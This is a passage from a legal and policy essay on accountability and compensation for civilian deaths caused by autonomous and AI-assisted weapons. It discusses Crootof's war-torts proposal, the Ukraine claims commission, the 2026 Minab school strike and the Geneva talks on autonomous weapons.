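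The payments may be too small to change much, though. If a weapon hits five wrong targets in 5,000 attacks, each mistake kills four civilians, and the state pays $1 million per death, the total is $20 million. That is $4,000 per attack, which adds little to the cost of a typical guided missile. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq, roughly half of what it paid in compensation for one airliner. A public list of the payments might deter a rich state more than the payments themselves.

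Abraham objects that Crootof blurs the line between permissible harm and wrongdoing. He would make a state pay only if it broke the laws of war, with aggravated damages if its war was unjust. This keeps reparation as a response to wrongdoing, but the villagers would get nothing if the launchers were real. In a passage Crootof quotes, Michael Reisman argues that calling deaths "collateral damage" may protect an army from criminal responsibility but should not release it from paying. Lazar's example of the stranger's cabin, where someone owes money without having done wrong, supports Reisman. Abraham's objection works better as a warning about labels, because a government could pay for a massacre and call it an accident if the same procedure covered lawful strikes and massacres without labeling them differently.

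### Who would make a state pay?

Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent. In April 2016 only 72 of the 193 members of the United Nations had accepted its jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal with a narrower remit, which states might find less threatening. Independent officials, whom she calls International Representative Plaintiffs, would sue on behalf of victims who could not afford to or whose governments preferred not to raise the matter.

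States would still have to agree to the tribunal. Crootof expects that after a disaster the public would demand punishment and courts would stretch criminal law to provide it, so governments should prefer civil liability. Bo noted in 2025 that there had been no prosecutions, which suggests that this pressure is still weak. Environmental law is also a discouraging precedent, since governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border pollution and few have come into force.

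She argues more persuasively that governments mind the blame more than the cost. The United States offered to compensate the families of Flight 655 within days, but it would not accept fault while others were calling the attack an atrocity and a massacre. The article of the Versailles Treaty that made Germany responsible for the Allies' losses became known as the War Guilt Clause, and Germans regarded it as a humiliation. A government could agree more easily to a payment that carried no suggestion of crime, though victims might want it less for the same reason.

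### The right to a remedy

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would prevent states from giving victims the remedy that human rights law requires. States must prosecute gross violations of human rights and serious violations of humanitarian law, and provide several forms of reparation. Human Rights Watch thinks that prosecutors would struggle to hold operators liable for a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow, and that making developers pay would be legally difficult. On this view, a scheme that only pays money would fulfil only part of the state's duty.

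A duty to prosecute cannot require a state to convict the innocent, so if nobody in Northland committed a crime, a thorough and honest investigation may satisfy the duty. The argument from this duty applies more strongly to Northland's earlier decision to use the weapon, because a state that fields a weapon knowing that nobody will be answerable for its mistakes has made the duty harder to perform. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

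Victims may also want a public finding that someone wronged them, which money doesn't provide. The law of state responsibility can provide part of this, because satisfaction may include an acknowledgement and an apology. The Flight 655 settlement included no admission of fault. Under Crootof's 2022 version, a state may have acted lawfully and so have no breach to acknowledge. Northland could still admit that its weapon destroyed the village, explain how it happened and publish the evidence. Some families might prefer that to a larger payment with no explanation.

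### The claims system for Ukraine

Ukraine and its supporters are building a system that would compensate victims without waiting for trials. It has three planned parts: a register that records claims, a commission that decides what each is worth, and a fund that pays them. According to the Register of Damage for Ukraine's *Functions and Scope of the Register*, the register opened in April 2024 and expects six to eight million claims, possibly ten million. It checks whether claims are eligible but cannot value or pay them.

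In late 2026 the commission did not yet exist. Its founding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), needs 25 ratifications, and those who ratify must together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. By 1 October 2026, 40 countries and the European Union had signed, but only nine countries and the Union had ratified, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). By mid-October the German parliament had also approved the convention, according to the news agency Ukrinform (2026). The register had opened all 43 of its claim categories on 30 September.

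People, companies and the Ukrainian state may claim for damage that Russia's unlawful acts caused in Ukraine on or after 24 February 2022. Russian nationals may claim only if they also hold another nationality. Members could later amend the convention to cover damage from February 2014 onward.

The published conditions for a death claim do not require the family to identify the weapon or whoever fired it. Register of Damage for Ukraine's *A2.1 Death of an immediate family member* requires a family tie or another legitimate interest, a death that resulted from Russia's full-scale invasion, and a link to Ukraine's territory. The register generally asks claimants what happened, where, when and from what cause, so a family may need to report a drone strike but would not need to know whether a person or a computer chose the target. Category A2.10 covers violations of human rights and humanitarian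 law that have no category of their own. According to Register of Damage for Ukraine's *Disclaimer, Information, and Instructions for the Claimants for category A2.10*, the perpetrators must be individuals or groups under Russian control, which could again make it necessary to find a human culprit. The commission's council has not yet written its own rules of evidence, which may be stricter.

The family can probably avoid the question of fault because the convention counts Russia's aggression itself as a wrongful act. The commission must assume that Russia is responsible for all the damage such acts caused. If the invasion was unlawful, the family should not have to prove that the particular strike also broke the laws of war. A software error would count the same as a deliberate attack, since neither would have happened without the invasion.

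Liability for aggression therefore avoids the responsibility gap, but only for payment. It relies on jus ad bellum and leaves open whether anyone should have tested the weapon better or kept it away from the town. It also needs broad agreement about who the aggressor was. Many wars produce no such agreement, but in this case the United Nations General Assembly had recognised in November 2022 that Russia must make reparation.

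The convention also does not guarantee that anyone will be paid. Its members expect Russia to fund the awards and have not agreed to pay them themselves. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows no Russian signature recorded up to July 2026. To join, Russia would have to accept responsibility under international law and promise to honour the commission's decisions. Courts in member countries cannot enforce those decisions unless their national law expressly allows it. Mykola Tochytskyi, Ukraine's representative at the Council of Europe, told reporters that trust in the system would not grow until people saw a first payment.

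The convention covers only Russia's acts and damage connected with Ukraine. Survivors can therefore claim if a Russian weapon destroys a village in Ukraine, but not if a Ukrainian weapon destroys one in Russia, even if the attack was unlawful. Survivors in Russia would have to rely on ordinary state responsibility and on their own government to bring the claim.

The convention does not specify what happens when a Ukrainian weapon destroys a Ukrainian village by mistake. The villagers could argue that Russia's invasion caused their loss, since Ukraine was defending itself. The United Nations commission that handled claims against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War set a precedent by accepting claims for damage from military operations by either side. If the new commission did the same, Russia would owe compensation for the error, while Ukraine, which chose and tested the weapon, would owe nothing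 under the convention.

In 2023 Crootof criticised such institutions for helping only "specific and politically popular populations". Under her 2022 proposal, each state would compensate the civilians its own forces harmed, whichever side started the war.

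## The Minab school strike and the Geneva talks of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Under Crootof's 2022 proposal, the families would only have to show that American forces fired the missiles, whereas in existing law the reason the missiles hit the school and who could have stopped them matter a great deal.

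### The strike and its victims

The missiles were Tomahawks, which the US Navy fires from ships at coordinates that people choose. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates for this strike. The Tomahawk was therefore not an autonomous weapon. If AI played a part, it was earlier, when the military was preparing its targets.

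Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counted three. Because war had broken out, the school had already started phoning parents to collect their children. One mother got the call at 11:08 and rang her husband. He reached the school at 11:20, just as a missile struck, and he and their nine-year-old daughter died.

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. On the day of the strike, the governor of Minab announced that 51 pupils had died, and by the next day the education ministry had raised this to 149. The reported death toll later reached 168. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Higher figures continued to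 circulate, including 168 children and 14 adults in Iranian state media and at least 168 dead in a July letter to Israel from a group of United Nations experts, published by OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office. Some of the confusion arose from the state of the bodies, about 40 percent of which rescuers could not at first identify. Most news reports described the school as a girls' school, but boys had classes on the ground floor, and 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

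### How a school stayed on the target list

The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. It became a separate school sometime between 2013 and 2016. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) lists changes visible in satellite images: a new fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website with photographs of the children. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the rest of the American military, still listed the building as part of the base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but the note never reached the target database.

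Human reviewers normally also check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel and pick out changes. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this before the strike, and that reviewers working from old information had little reason to doubt the target.

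A later CNN report makes that excuse harder to accept. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If this is right, the reviewers had a reason to look again, even if nothing on their screens mentioned a school.

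Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the error. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that runs on Palantir software, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Semafor's sources nevertheless blamed people for the school strike, and by late March officials had called an AI error unlikely.

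In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigation named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, which include AI in only one of the four causes and fault people's reliance on it. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) think that, across the whole campaign, the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people in charge may have been unable to keep up.

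The two versions differ less than their headlines suggest. Nobody has shown that Maven misclassified the school as a naval building, because the wrong label predated the war by years. Orenstein worries that if software takes in old labels without checking them, it may make a mistake look like the result of analysis, which he compares to laundering. Whether this happened at Minab depends on what the reviewers saw and how much time they had, and the Pentagon has the records needed to settle the question.

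### Unlawful, but a crime?

Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, separates the question of whether the strike broke humanitarian law from the question of whether anyone committed a war crime. He concludes that it did break humanitarian law, on two grounds. The first is that armies may attack only military objectives, and a working school is not one. The United States could contest this ground because it holds that a reasonable belief in good faith is enough. The second, stronger ground is that those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, given the time and resources they have. The base was a fixed site, the Americans could photograph it from above, and the label was about ten years out of date. The planners were choosing buildings for the opening day of a war that their own side started, so they lacked the excuse for not checking that an officer under fire might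 have had. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about precautions two weeks earlier.

Orenstein thinks a war crimes conviction is unlikely, because the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. He thinks a case based on command responsibility is nearly as unpromising without evidence that commanders received a specific warning about the wrong label. He wrote in March, before CNN reported the alerts, which weaken his conclusion. It may still hold, because a warning that data are old is not a warning that a particular building is full of children.

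The UN fact-finding mission on Iran took the opposite view on 17 September. It found that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. Much of the disagreement is over whether recklessness is enough to convict, which lawyers were already disputing in connection with autonomous weapons. If recklessness is enough, the ignored alerts could be the most important evidence in the case.

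There was probably too little time between the missiles for anyone to see what the first had done and stop the rest. A teacher who was in the schoolyard told reporters that the second missile came less than a minute after the first, and a surviving pupil said it came a few seconds after. Orenstein describes a longer pause, in which the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents before another missile hit that room. But the mother's call at 11:08 suggests that the phoning began before any missile landed. On this evidence, the case depends on what people did in the days and years before the strike.

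Lawyers were still working on the case in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines the evidence on whether the strike violated humanitarian law, and its companion article addresses American accountability.

### A public account

Justice after war normally follows a peace settlement. There was no settlement in late November 2026, when Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, but a government can explain a single strike while the fighting continues.

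President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that its commander said on 19 May the full investigation was "coming to an end". An official later told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

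By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In Airwars' records up to June, the nearest thing to an official acknowledgement is a statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The review was still secret when Bloomberg published its investigation in September.

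One American politician, Senator John Kennedy, did apologise, telling reporters, "I'm just so sorry it happened. It was a mistake" (quoted in Lawfare). But a senator cannot give the formal acknowledgement that a state owes for an unlawful act. Bridgeman and Goodman (2026), in *The Bipartisan Iran War Commission We Need*, want Congress to set up a commission on the errors made in going to war and in waging it. It could explain why the country went to war and why the school was on the list. A short official statement about the school would be a start for the families, and could be made before any commission is set up.

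### Punishment

Orenstein's preferred charge is dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and through negligence or worse failed to carry it out. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. Dereliction is therefore much easier to prove than a war crime, and the reported alerts would help to prove it.

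Dereliction covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst who failed to update the database could not be charged with it. The charge also requires a failure by a particular person, and Orenstein himself describes the problem as systemic, since a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same old data would have found nothing wrong. An officer might truthfully say that everyone trusted the database. The best candidate for a charge is probably whoever saw the alerts and decided to go ahead, but outsiders could learn who that was only from the unpublished findings.

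A conviction for dereliction might also disappoint the families, because it would establish that an officer neglected his duties, which is an inadequate description of the deaths of 123 children. May would ask the families to give up a trial only if it would badly damage reconciliation. The two countries are still fighting, so there is little reconciliation for a trial to damage.

### Compensation

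If Orenstein is right about precautions, the United States has breached an obligation and owes reparation under the ordinary law of state responsibility. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for full reparation to the victims and their families, including restitution, rehabilitation and compensation. The United States could also make ex gratia payments without accepting blame, as it did for Flight 655. At the same rate per death, a settlement for the 157 people whom Airwars has named would cost between $30 million and $40 million, before adjusting for inflation since 1996.

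Dividing the money would be harder than finding it. A rule based on lost earnings would give little for the death of a seven-year-old, and less in a poor town than in a rich one. A local journalist told the newspaper Shargh that most people in Minab are poor and that many of the children had nobody to search for them. He met a boy who was looking for his sisters and said they had no parents. Lazar's complaint that compensation favours those who had most to lose applies fairly strongly here, and paying the same sum for each death would largely address it.

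The survivors need money for treatment as well. Airwars lists at least 95 wounded. One father said his family had spent tens of millions of tomans on his daughter's injuries and received no government help. The rehabilitation Amnesty asks for would probably help her more than a share of a settlement paid years later, as the one for Flight 655 was.

The families would have to rely on Iran to bring the legal claim. The UN report that condemned the strike also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity against its own population. Direct payments to the families, or a fund that deals with them itself, would not depend on that government.

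### Reform

The American military closed a programme for preventing this kind of mistake before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a strategy launched in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack. The administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one.

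The Decoder reports that since the strike the Pentagon has unveiled an initiative for agentic AI, software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Some targeting experts hope that such software will compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer discrepancies to a person. This might well have saved the school, which was listed online. But according to CNN's sources, the existing platform already produced alerts, and people overrode them because they were in a hurry. Another alert helps only if somebody has the time to read it and the authority to take a building off the list. The military has been cutting the staff who would do this.

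### If the weapon had chosen the school

The Minab strike left no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because people kept the old label, created the coordinates and approved the attack. Suppose instead that the navy had launched an autonomous weapon to find and destroy naval buildings in Minab, and it had selected the school.

The duty to verify would still apply, but to an earlier decision. Because nobody would have chosen the school as a target, the planners would have had to check the area in which they let the weapon search. For a fixed base in a town, they could have listed every building beforehand and excluded the school, so Orenstein's argument about precautions would still hold almost unchanged. It would fail if they had taken these precautions properly and the weapon had attacked the school anyway. The United States might then owe nothing under existing law for a reasonable mistake,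 though under Crootof's 2022 version of war torts it would owe the same as before.

Punishment would change more. The case would no longer include the officers who created the coordinates or anyone who ignored an alert about this building. A prosecutor could consider only the people who tested the weapon, set its search area and launched it, and could not charge them with dereliction if they had worked carefully.

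With an autonomous weapon, a public account might be more precise about which image the weapon matched and at what second, but less able to explain why it mistook a playground for part of a naval base. Reform would be simpler in one respect, because every weapon with the same software would share the fault and the navy could withdraw them all. In the Minab case, by contrast, investigators have to work out which other entries in an enormous database are ten years old.

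### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

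The United States and Russia resisted binding rules in the years before the conference, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Minab partly supports this argument, because the duty to verify targets was clear enough to condemn the strike without a new treaty. But four months later the government that fired the missiles had still not directly accepted the blame, so clear rules on conduct are evidently not enough to get the families an answer.

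In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding, and none of them mentions compensation for victims. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Tomahawks at Minab, or to software that only helps people choose targets. A duty to keep targeting records, publish findings by a deadline and compensate the families would be useful whether a person or a machine chose the target.
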